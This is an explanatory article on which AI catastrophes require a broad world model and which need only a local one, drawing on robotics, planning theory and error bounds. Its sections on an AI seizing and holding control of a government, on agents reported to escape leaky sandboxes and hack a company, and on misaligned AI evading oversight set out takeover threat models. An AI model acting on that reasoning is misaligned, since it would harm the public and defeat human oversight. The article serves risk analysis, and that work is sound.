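# Which AI catastrophes require an accurate model of the whole world, and which require only a local one

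## What a world model is, and what makes it local or global

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen next and what its own actions will change. Engineers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have worked with the idea for decades, mostly to build machines that plan. It also bears on the public debate about AI safety. The catastrophes people warn about range from a computer attack that gets out of hand to a deliberate seizure of power, and they differ in how much of the world an AI system would have to predict, and how well, to cause them.

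Before a small delivery robot rolls forward along a pavement, it predicts that its front wheel will drop off the kerb ahead, that the pedestrian on the left will keep walking, and that the cyclist behind will overtake if the robot slows down. The robot's world model includes both predictions that depend on what it does, such as the wheel dropping, and predictions that don't, such as the pedestrian walking on.

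Zhu (2026) puts this in standard notation in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At time t, the world is in state sₜ, which the robot's sensors capture only partially, and the robot takes action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, e), where e is the specific environment, such as a particular street. A model that predicts the effects of actions is a learned approximation of some part of p. Zhu defines a world model more broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps a system understand, predict or decide.

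Such a model can be explicit or implicit. A robot with an explicit model computes forecasts, so it can compare several moves before making one. A robot with an implicit model may have only a policy, a rule that turns the task and the history of what it has sensed and done into the next action. If it learned by trial and error to brake at kerbs, it may have no component that outputs "the wheel will drop". We can infer that it has captured something about kerbs because it brakes in the right places. Zhu treats policies and forecasts as derived from one joint probability distribution over actions and observations, with a policy giving the next action and a forecast giving what the robot will observe after an action. Large language models may have acquired implicit models by learning to predict the next piece of a text, since much text describes what people did and what happened as a result.

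An implicit model counts as much as an explicit one in judging a catastrophe scenario. If a system reliably acts as though it could foresee the consequences, it matters little whether anyone can find the forecast inside it.

### Breadth and accuracy

A world model's breadth is how many parts of the world it covers (machines, people, institutions, states), and its accuracy is how close its predictions come to what happens. These two properties are easily confused, but a model can have either without the other.

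A world model can be narrow or broad, and either kind can be accurate or inaccurate. A tide table is narrow and accurate. It covers only the height of the water in one harbour and is seldom far off. A delivery robot that learned to brake on dry pavement has a model that is just as narrow, but the model is wrong on the first icy morning. A conspiracy theory is broad and inaccurate. It covers governments, banks and newspapers and explains how each controls the others, but it predicts badly. An experienced bank regulator can have a model that is broad and fairly accurate. The regulator expects that the failure of one large bank will make other banks hold on to their cash, send depositors to withdraw their savings, and push the government to step in. All of this may be right even though the regulator could not give the day or name the depositors.

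The regulator's model is coarse but not inaccurate, because it leaves out nearly every detail but gets right the few things it does predict. Zhu argues that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose, and that different models can describe the world at different levels of abstraction. We can therefore judge a model's accuracy only with respect to particular properties. A coarse forecast of a bank run might serve a finance minister well but be useless to someone deciding which branch to queue at.

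A local model covers only the part of the world a task directly involves. For a robot travelling along a pavement, that is the few metres around it and anyone there. A global model covers people, institutions and states and how they affect one another, even if only coarsely. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two, and a model that is broad enough for one task can be too narrow for the next. "An accurate model of the whole world" has to be both broad and accurate, but a scenario might require only a rough global model, or a local model that is very precise.

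### Checking instead of predicting

How much a system must predict also depends on how soon it can detect its errors. The horizon of a plan is the number of steps ahead it must be right before anyone can check its results. Feedback is information from the world about whether the last action worked, received in time to change the next one. The delivery robot needs only a short horizon because its sensors give it feedback many times a second.

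The idea that acting and checking can replace predicting owes much to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. His *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) reacted against a generation of robots that modelled their surroundings before acting. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, and the Cart at Stanford sensed their surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, and passed it to a planner, which could work out a path from the model alone. Both robots were extremely slow, and much of the computing went to perception and model-building, with relatively little going to planning and movement. They also needed their surroundings to stay still. The Cart failed even when only the sun moved, because the shifting shadows confused its estimate of its own position.

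Brooks's first robot of the new kind, Allen, relied on its sensors rather than an internal map. It read its sonar continuously and steered away from anything close, including people. By Brooks's account, it outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation. He summarised the lesson as "The world is its own best model." He held that a complete internal model of the surroundings was impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent behaviour. One of his examples is Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that had to avoid bees. Pengi tracked "the bee that is chasing me now" rather than recording each bee under its own label. This might not be the same bee as two minutes earlier, but that did not matter for getting away. Because Pengi could look again, it did not need to remember what it had seen or know about the other bees.

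Brooks notes that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's, so the two robots do not make a clean comparison. Allen also wasn't purely reactive. A higher layer picked a goal and headed for it while the lower layer avoided obstacles. Critics often took an earlier paper by Brooks to advocate no representation of the world at all, a complaint he mentions in a passage that *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review, quotes. The 1991 memo is more moderate. It allows a robot to keep internal state but rules out a central model that everything else depends on. Brooks believed the approach would eventually extend to all of intelligence, and called this an empirical question.

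The slogan is also conditional. The world can stand in for a model only where a system can observe the relevant part of it and get feedback quickly, and where a wrong move does little harm. A hallway meets these conditions for a robot with sonar, but sonar can't show how a government will respond next month.

People have long disagreed about whether a robot like Allen has a model at all. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and simple robots that manage with no apparent model look like counterexamples. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outside observer can interpret a system that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its environment, and its behaviour as updating those beliefs. But the observer supplies the interpretation,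 and the beliefs may be trivial. On this view, the argument over whether Allen "has" a model is partly about words. In practice, what matters is how much of the world the model covers, and Allen's covers almost none of it. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that systems able to pursue many different goals must have learned a non-trivial world model.

### Grades of catastrophe

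A catastrophe is harm on the scale of whole societies, well beyond the people and organisations where it began. The word covers very different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people who quote a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI brings disaster, may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people can therefore give the same number but mean different outcomes.

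Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the outcomes with some care. The mildest grade is a severe but recoverable disaster. People survive, they keep or can rebuild enough of what civilisation needs, and they still have a real say in what happens next. The other three grades are permanent:

- **Extinction** means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. An event that killed billions would fall short of it if anyone survived.
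- **Irreversible collapse** means that humans survive but have lost for good the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Recovery need not bring back today's institutions, and a collapse that lasts for centuries is still recoverable if rebuilding remains possible.
- **Permanent disempowerment** means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic way of getting it back. People might be numerous and well off, and no acute disaster need have come first.

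These outcomes can overlap, and any of them could happen without the others. Sienicki and Sienicki use two probabilities to separate a catastrophe from the permanent outcomes that might follow it. Let p be the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once it has happened. The chance of a permanent outcome that includes such a catastrophe is then p × (1 − Q). With invented figures of 10 percent for p and 95 percent for Q, that chance is 0.5 percent. The total chance of a permanent outcome also includes cases without a catastrophe, such as a slow loss of influence. We can learn little about Q from evidence about p, so showing that AI could do enormous damage is only the first step in arguing that it could end humanity.

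The grade also changes what a scenario's proponent must explain. Human populations are spread out, they differ in how much they depend on infrastructure, and survivors adapt. An agent that set out to cause extinction would have to anticipate these obstacles. A process that nobody steers does not need to anticipate them, but its proponent must explain why it would not stop before causing extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki's scheme is conceptual. It sorts scenarios but does not rank them by probability, set a numerical threshold for collapse, calibrate its scale of human agency, or estimate how likely extinction is.

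ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), by the Associated Press reporters Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan, surveys the wide range of scenarios in public discussion, beginning with nuclear war. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of the safeguards in command and control, though this could change if AI entered the chain of decision or gained unauthorised access. The survey then turns to an engineered disease, where RAND still envisioned humans overseeing and carrying out the attack. It also covers misalignment, in which AI systems act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight, and the old thought experiment of a machine that turns the Earth into paper clip factories. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory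 council on frontier risks, dismissed the arguments as "sci-fi". Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns, conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In some of the surveyed scenarios AI gives a human attacker technical help, while in others it acts on its own against resistance, and these require quite different predictive abilities.

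### Whether a patchy world model is a reason for calm

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs AMI Labs, a company that develops world models, is the best-known person arguing for calm about AI. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that large language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). On the same day, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He thinks that outside mathematics and software, today's systems reproduce knowledge that people have already accumulated and do not understand the real world well enough. He also expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, which he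 thinks rules out the sudden appearance of an all-powerful machine.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the same award, concludes that humanity is losing control of the same technology. In the Korea Times article *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he names autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, as the central threat because they can breach computer security and manipulate people.

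LeCun may be wrong about how patchy current systems' understanding is, which can be measured. But even if he is right, his comments on a recent incident show why calm does not follow directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them, were leaky and badly designed. That diagnosis may well be correct, but it is about the barriers. By LeCun's account, these agents had a poor grasp of the world, yet they got into another company's systems because they only needed to predict how some computers would respond.

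That break-in was not a catastrophe, and a larger event might require a better understanding of the world. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that harm does not always require broad excellence, since a narrow ability can have large consequences if it works through a powerful interface or feeds into a critical decision. To conclude that AI will not cause a catastrophe because it understands the world poorly, LeCun must also assume that a catastrophe requires the system behind it to predict a large part of the world well. That assumption is plausible for a plan to outmanoeuvre governments over several years, but much less so for damage that spreads through connections the system does not need to understand.

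## Breaking a scenario into steps and listing what each must predict

To judge whether a catastrophe requires a broad world model, an analyst specifies the final outcome, lists in order the steps that lead to it and the barriers in the way, and identifies what someone or something must predict at each step.

### Endpoints, steps and barriers

The first step is to define the endpoint, because it determines what counts as success. A usable endpoint includes the severity, extent and duration of the harm. "Card payments stop across one country for a week" is an endpoint. So is "card payments stop and the country never regains a working economy", which requires far more to go wrong. "An AI attacks the banking system" is too vague to analyse.

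*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers one published method for laying out the chain of events. It splits each of six commonly discussed risks into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it, and a consequence. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is the displacement of human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Chin then draws a flowchart of one example of each risk and marks where safeguards could interrupt it. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps and treat disaster as the default once a superintelligence exists, so the flowchart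 for that risk has to take its steps from a work of fiction.

Sienicki and Sienicki's pathway-and-barrier approach uses a longer chain, in which a hazardous process has effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail. Gradual disempowerment has a different chain, in which people hand over authority, lose practical influence, and finally lose any realistic way of getting it back. Both chains need a separate argument for each link.

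A chain of events has barriers between its links. For an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions, Sienicki and Sienicki list these barriers as alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery. Some chains bypass some of these barriers, as when misuse begins with a system that does exactly what its user asks. The number of barriers is a poor guide to safety, because two backup systems that share a power supply can fail together.

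Barriers also differ in how much foresight it takes to get past them. A firewall with fixed rules will behave tomorrow as it did today, but a security team investigates what happened and changes the rules, so a plan to get past the team has to allow for what its members will do next.

### The demand profile

Neither of these methods measures how much of the world a system must predict. Chin rates risks on seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, whether humans or AIs cause it, how many agents take part, whether the causal path is linear, whether the harm reaches outsiders, and whether it is direct or indirect. Two risks could score the same on all seven even if one required a model of a single computer network and the other required a model of several governments.

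The demand profile rates each step of a scenario on seven points: the breadth of the predictions it requires, their accuracy, how far ahead they must reach (horizon), the feedback, the chance to try again after a failure (retries), whether anyone will notice and fight back (opposition), and who supplies the knowledge (the AI, a human operator, or nobody). The profile is this reference's own way of organising the comparison, not an established instrument.

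On most of these points, a scenario is as demanding as its hardest step, since a system that can't manage that step can't complete the plan. Errors also build up between steps and retries can offset them, so the net effect has to be calculated. Adding the seven ratings into one score would be a mistake, because a plan that is impossible in one respect will fail however easy it is in the other six.

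### When a local model is enough

Breadth is the hardest of the seven to rate, because almost everything affects everything else a little. A payment firm depends on electricity, which depends on the weather and on fuel prices. If every such dependency counted, every task would need a global model.

Research on planning among many agents offers a way to limit what must be predicted, called influence-based abstraction. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) introduce the idea in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* with the example of a cook and a waiter. The waiter may not need to know how the cook prepares a dish, only how long it will take.

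To make this precise, they describe the world as a set of variables and divide it from one agent's point of view. The local variables must include everything that directly affects what the agent observes or its reward, which measures how well it is doing. All other variables are outside. The few outside variables that directly affect the local ones are the influence sources, and the rest of the outside world can affect the agent only through them. For the waiter, the moment when the dish is ready is an influence source, and the oven's temperature matters only because it changes that moment.

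The agent then needs to know how its local variables respond to its own actions and to the influence sources, and it needs a prediction of what the influence sources will do. In simplified notation:

P(x′ | x, d, a) = Σᵤ P(x′ | x, a, u) · I(u | d)

In this equation, x is the current local state, x′ is the next one, a is the agent's action and u is a possible value of the influence sources. The term d is enough of the agent's local history that remembering more would not improve the prediction of u, and I(u | d) is the probability of u given d. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that an agent planning with this smaller model can do exactly as well as one planning with a model of everything.

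*Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (He, Suau and Oliehoek, 2020) describes a planner that controls the central traffic light in a grid of nine junctions and tries to keep as few vehicles as possible at its own junction. The local variables are the cars in its own lanes, and the planner also needs a prediction of which cars are about to arrive from outside. As an invented example, suppose that three cars are waiting at a red light, that the last of them has just pulled up, and that in this situation another car arrives in the next time step 60 percent of the time. If the light stays red, the queue has a 60 percent chance of growing to four cars and a 40 percent chance of staying at three. The planner can compare that with the expected result of turning green. It makes no difference to this calculation whether the cars are coming from a football match or avoiding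 a closed road.

The light's history matters because its past actions can affect the traffic that reaches it later. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, simulate a network of four junctions in which cars leaving one junction may re-enter it from another direction and affect what the other lights do. A local model can handle this if it takes account of the cars the light has recently released when predicting arrivals.

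Which variables count as local depends on the system's goal. If the same traffic light had to reduce queues across the whole town, the cars at every junction would be local variables, because they would all count towards its success. The endpoint of a scenario therefore strongly affects how broad a model it requires. Local variables can also be far away. A share price on another continent is local for a system whose success depends directly on it.

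The proof takes the prediction of outside influence as given, but computing that prediction exactly is usually intractable. The proof also assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies. Congeduti and colleagues point out that a fixed policy can be a rule for learning from experience, so the assumption allows for an opponent who adapts. But to predict such an opponent, the agent has to know how the opponent learns, which is much harder than knowing how often cars arrive.

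In practice, then, the prediction of outside influence will be approximate. Congeduti and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

loss ≤ 2h²|R| · ε

The loss is how much total reward the agent gives up by planning with the approximate prediction. h is the number of time steps, |R| is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, and ε is the largest prediction error at any time and after any history. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. If a car has a 65 percent chance of arriving and the model predicts 60 percent, the error is 0.05 for "arrives" plus 0.05 for "does not", or 0.1.

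With |R| set to 1 and a plan of five steps, that error guarantees that the agent loses at most 5, out of a possible 10. With ten steps the limit is 20, which is also the most the agent could lose, so the guarantee adds no information. The limit grows with the square of the number of steps, while the maximum possible loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If the plan is twice as long, the agent's predictions of the outside world need half the error to keep the limit at the same fraction of the maximum loss.

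This is a worst case, and the experiments are more encouraging. Congeduti and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the outside influence in three small problems, including the four-junction network, and the agents did better as the average prediction error fell. In experiments by He and colleagues, a planner could even do better with a rough model of its surroundings than with an accurate one. Their local simulator, which used a learned predictor of outside influence, ran more than twice as many simulations in the same time as a simulator of all nine junctions. When the planner had little time to decide, it controlled the traffic light better with the local simulator, but this advantage shrank as the time limit grew.

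He and colleagues also tested a game in which each player tries to grab one of two neighbouring chairs. The local simulator did about as well as the full one, and its computing time barely rose as the number of players went from 5 to 129. Replacing the learned predictor with random guesses about the neighbours made the results much worse. Accurate prediction seemed to matter more when the neighbours' choices had a stronger effect on whether the player got a chair.

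Nobody has computed an influence source for a real catastrophe scenario, so applying the test to one requires judgement. The analyst can still look for two specific conditions. A local model is likely to be enough if only a few variables directly determine success and the outside world affects them through a few predictable channels.

### Models that cover only some actions

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) calls a model partial if it predicts the results of only some actions, or only some features of those results. A related idea is that a model is value-equivalent to the real world, for a given set of plans, if it assigns each plan the value it would really have, even if it gets other things wrong. For example, a driver who thinks a road is closed for a parade, when it has actually flooded, will still pick the right detour.

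The 2025 proof in *General agents contain world models* concerned systems that can pursue many different goals. In February 2026 Khetarpal and colleagues proved a counterpart for systems with a limited set of aims. They consider actions that an agent's situation affords, meaning that the action will do roughly what the agent intends. A gripper next to a block affords picking it up, and a gripper across the room does not. If an agent reliably completes tasks made up of as many as n such actions and goals, its policy must encode predictions of what the afforded actions do. The typical error in those predictions is

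φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)))

where ζ is how far the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible. With a shortfall of 10 percentage points, the typical error is about 0.11 for tasks of 25 parts and 0.055 for tasks of 100.

Competence at a limited set of aims implies only a partial world model. If a system reliably breaks into computers, an observer can infer that it predicts computers well, but not whether it predicts parliaments well. The theorem sets only a minimum, so the system may still have a broader model. It also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which would not hold if some harm were irreversible.

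A narrow model can be an advantage because it leaves fewer plans to search. If a goal requires the right sequence of six actions, there are 64 million possible sequences with 20 options at each step, but only 15,625 with 5 options. Khetarpal and colleagues asked a language model to plan how a simulated robot arm should move three blocks close together. When it considered every possible action, it found no successful plan in four simulations. When it considered only the actions it judged to be affordances, it found one after 2.75 simulations on average. But a search limited to a partial model will never find the plan if the model leaves out a necessary action, so Khetarpal and colleagues have the search occasionally try actions outside the model.

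### Who supplies the knowledge

In a misuse scenario, much of the knowledge a step requires comes from the person in charge rather than the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki summarise this in two schematic lists of risk factors. For an AI that acts on its own against its developers' intentions, the factors are capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time, strategic competence (the ability to anticipate how others will respond), degree of misalignment and the weakness of the safeguards. For misuse, they list only capability, access, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of the safeguards. They add that a factor left off the list may still matter.

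Misuse scenarios therefore demand less of the AI. In Chin's biological example, a human attacker decides what to do and carries it out, and AI makes some of the steps easier. The scenario as a whole may require just as much knowledge, but a person who has worked in an institution for twenty years already has a decent model of it, so an AI helping that person needs to fill only the gaps. The danger then depends partly on how many people have both the knowledge and the wish to do harm.

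Harm can spread through a system without anyone understanding the links it travels through. For example, a branch that falls on a power line can start a blackout that spreads across the electricity grid and then to everything that runs on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that one consequential action could set off failures that continue even if no AI is directing them or still running. Systems that share a model or a data source can also make the same mistake at the same time without coordinating.

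Someone proposing a scenario of cascading failures must identify the first failure, the dependencies that spread it, and the reasons backups and emergency procedures would not stop it. They don't have to explain how an AI could foresee the whole cascade. A cascade can do a lot of damage, but it is a poor way to achieve a particular aim, because unless someone steers it, it stops wherever the connections end or a safeguard holds.

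### Two profiles compared

The table applies the demand profile to two simplified cases: one firm's payment service is interrupted for an afternoon, and an AI system controls a national government for a year. The ratings are judgements about what each case would require.

| | Interrupting one firm's payment service | Holding control of a national government for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The firm's payment systems and the people who run them | Ministries, courts, armed forces, banks, the public and other states, and how they affect one another |
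| Accuracy | High for how the systems respond, rough for the staff | Rough on most matters, high for the few reactions that could end control |
| Horizon | Short, because results show within minutes | Long for some decisions, whose effects take months to appear |
| Feedback | Fast and clear: payments go through or they don't | Mixed: open refusal shows at once, fading loyalty does not |
| Retries | Often possible until the firm notices | Few, because a failed attempt can expose the whole plan |
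| Opposition | The firm's staff and suppliers, for a few hours | Much of the state and perhaps other states, all year |
| Who supplies the knowledge | The AI, a human operator, or nobody if the cause is an accident | The AI and any human allies |

The payment case passes the test for needing only a local model. Success depends on whether one service is running, and outside events affect that service mainly through the staff who try to restore it and the suppliers they call. A system that knew nothing about interest rates or elections could cause the outage, and so could a faulty automatic update, without anyone intending or predicting anything. An afternoon without payments at one firm is far from a catastrophe, but larger scenarios often begin with a step like this. Whether they require a model of the whole world depends on the later steps, especially on whether the harm spreads by itself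 or someone has to direct it.

The government case fails the test. Controlling a government means getting its institutions to obey, so the institutions are local variables and the AI cannot leave them out of its model. Their reactions also depend on one another. Whether a general obeys, for example, may depend on whether the general expects the courts and the other generals to obey. Everyone involved can also watch what the AI does and adapt. The AI therefore needs a global model, though possibly a coarse one. It would need to predict a general strike or an army mutiny early enough to respond, but not what each official will say at each meeting.

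A controller can lower these demands by correcting its course from week to week, since it then does not need a year-long forecast to stay in power for a year. Human allies inside the state would lower them further by bringing their own knowledge of how it works, perhaps enough to make the case closer to misuse than to a takeover by AI alone. Someone would still have to anticipate organised resistance.

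### Other routes to the same endpoint

Breaking a scenario into steps can make almost any danger look small. If a scenario has six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has only a 26 percent chance, and a more detailed breakdown would give a lower figure. Critics object that estimates built from long lists of premises, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's conditions for takeover, understate the risk because a plan that fails at one step might reach the same endpoint another way.

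The objection's arithmetic is correct. If ten independent routes to an endpoint each have a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. But routes to the same endpoint often depend on the same things. If all ten require one unlikely condition and succeed whenever it holds, the total chance is still 5 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki say that blocking one link reduces the risk from that pathway, but that an analyst has to examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before drawing conclusions about the overall risk. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart shows a single scenario and that other plausible ones exist.

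Alternative routes matter even more when the question is what a catastrophe requires. An endpoint requires a global model only if every route to it does, so one plausible route that needs only a local model is enough to refute the claim. The analyst should therefore profile several routes and look for demands that all of them share. An AI might gain control of a government by force, through legal appointment or by persuasion. These routes begin very differently, but in each case the AI must then keep control for a year among people who can organise against it, so it always needs to predict their responses. The routes to a payment outage, by contrast, share little beyond an effect on a few computers.

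This does not fully answer the objection, since analysts can compare only the routes they have thought of. They are probably most likely to miss routes where harm spreads without a plan, because imagining what a clever attacker would do does not help find them.

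## How much error a plan can bear, and when feedback makes up for it

A long plan can fail even if every prediction behind it is nearly right, because small errors build up. The demand profile rates accuracy, horizon, feedback and retries separately, but a system that does well on one of them can often do badly on another and still succeed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn to earn rewards, have quantified these trade-offs.

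### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has H steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The total reward, called the return, is then at most H. The planner's model is slightly wrong. For any situation and action, it misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability among the possible next outcomes. For example, if a door has a 90 percent chance of opening and the model predicts 91 percent, the model misplaces 0.01 of the probability.

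The simulation lemma limits how far the model's forecast of a plan's return can be from the return the plan would really earn. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the first proof to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. The argument is short. At the start, the model and the world agree about the situation. After one step there is at most an ε chance that they have come apart, after two steps at most 2ε, and after t steps at most tε. Once they have come apart, the forecast of a single reward can be wrong by at most 1. Adding up the possible errors over the whole plan gives

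0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2

As a share of the best possible return, this bound is ε(H − 1)/2, or roughly εH/2. With ε at 0.01, the forecast can be off by about 5 percent for a plan of 10 steps and about 25 percent for 50 steps. At 200 steps the bound is practically 100 percent, the largest error any forecast could have, so it rules out almost nothing. The bound on total error grows with the square of the plan's length, as does Congeduti and colleagues' bound for approximate predictions of outside influence.

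This sum is too pessimistic for long plans because it counts the model and the world as diverging again after they have already diverged. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) instead use the probability that the two still match after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. This barely changes the limit at 10 steps, but at 200 steps it lowers the limit from almost 100 percent to about 57 percent.

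They also prove that no smaller limit is possible, using an example much like this one. A machine earns 1 at every step for as long as it works. The model predicts that it will work forever, but at each step it has a 1 percent chance of breaking for good. Over 200 steps the model forecasts a return of 200, but the real average is about 87. The worst case is therefore an error about a rare, permanent event. A driver who misjudges one bend can steer back, but a conspirator who overlooks a 1 percent daily chance of exposure has only a 13 percent chance of lasting 200 days.

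The lemma covers the forecast for one fixed plan. A planner that uses such forecasts to choose between plans can both underrate the best plan and overrate the one it picks. Lobel and Parr show that it can therefore lose up to twice the lemma's figure, or about 9 percent of the best possible return for 10 steps. Forecast errors reduce the return only when they change which plan ranks first. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that the planner loses nothing if the best plan leads the others by more than twice the forecast error.

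Lee and colleagues also consider the case in which only the final outcome counts, which is closer to most catastrophe scenarios. The error can then be as large as Hε, the number of steps times the error per step, which is about double the earlier figure. With a 1 percent error per step, this bound is 10 percent for 10 steps. At 100 steps it reaches 100 percent and no longer rules out any amount of error.

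In practice ε is hard to know, because it is the model's largest error across all situations. Luo and colleagues describe a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the model's training data, plus a term for how far the plan departs from the behaviour in that data. A model trained on ordinary events therefore gives its weakest guarantee for a plan that nobody has tried.

A planner can avoid some of the build-up of error by predicting several steps at once instead of feeding each prediction back into the model. Luo and colleagues add that these longer predictions are harder to learn and may have larger errors of their own. Still, the bank regulator's coarse model works this way.

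### Looking less far ahead

If forecasts get worse with distance, a planner with a poor model may do better to ignore the distant future. In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained why this can hold even when the distant future matters to the task. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate their bound, which in simplified notation is

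loss ≤ (T − L) + 2L(L − 1)e

T is roughly the number of steps that matter to the task, L is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and e is the model's error, which shrinks as the planner gathers data. The loss is the return the planner forgoes, with rewards of at most 1 per step. The first term is the loss from looking only L steps ahead, and it falls as L grows. The second is the loss from accumulated model error, and it rises roughly with the square of L.

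If 100 steps of a task matter and the model's error e is 0.01, a planner that looks 100 steps ahead has no guarantee, because the bound on its loss is 198 and the most it could lose is 100. The bound is lowest, at 87, when the planner looks about 25 steps ahead, but that is still a weak guarantee. Halving e doubles the best horizon to about 50 steps, but it takes four times as much data, because e falls only with the square root of the number of observations.

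A longer horizon also gives the planner more plans that might be best. The more of them it compares, the more likely it is to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. The full formula accounts for this because e rises with the number of plans that might be best.

Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in a toy world with ten states and two actions. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 observations of each action in each state. With more observations, the planner lost less and its best horizon was longer.

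The best planning horizon can also differ from place to place. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested agents in a four-room maze, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. An agent that looked equally far ahead everywhere never settled on a good policy. An agent that learned where its model was unreliable, and looked less far ahead there, did better than both that agent and one with no model. By the same logic, a system that understands computers well and people badly could make long plans about computers, but would have to take short steps with people and adjust to their responses.

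### What competence at many goals implies

The simulation lemma starts from a model's accuracy and limits how badly a plan can go. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, works in the opposite direction. It starts from an agent's success and limits how wrong its model can be. The main theorem is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. P̂ is the estimate of P that an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone. The agent can handle goals of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80 percent as often as the best agent could.

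Suppose an action works half the time, so P is 0.5, and an agent achieves 80% of the best possible success rate, so δ is 0.2. If the agent can handle sequences of 11 sub-goals, the observer's estimate of P is off by at most 0.25, so it could fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. With sequences of 201 sub-goals, the maximum error is 0.056. Even a poor agent must have learned a lot if its goals are long. If δ is 0.8, so the agent achieves only a fifth of the best possible success rate on sequences of 201 sub-goals, the estimate is still within about 0.11 of P.

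The proof relies on forced choices. In a simple example, a lever sometimes releases a red ball. The observer asks the agent to pull it 100 times and to commit beforehand to a goal of either at most k red balls or more than k. A competent agent commits to the more likely goal. The observer repeats the question with different values of k to find where the agent switches goals. If it switches at around 50, the observer can infer from its choices that the lever releases a red ball about half the time. Using more pulls makes the estimate more precise.

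The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the agent with sequences of 201 sub-goals and δ at 0.2 could be wrong by 0.011, which is more than P. A very capable agent might therefore not know whether such an event can happen at all. Yet a 1 percent risk of permanent failure at each step ruins a long plan, as in the example of the machine that breaks for good.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records of random behaviour could handle longer goals. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly as the inverse square root of goal length, as the theorem predicts, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. Those failures violate the theorem's assumption that the shortfall δ applies to all goals.

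A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, meaning results that must follow from the next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices show at most which action is likelier to work, so nobody can use them to narrow down the probabilities themselves. An agent needs a world model only when its goals have several parts that take several steps.

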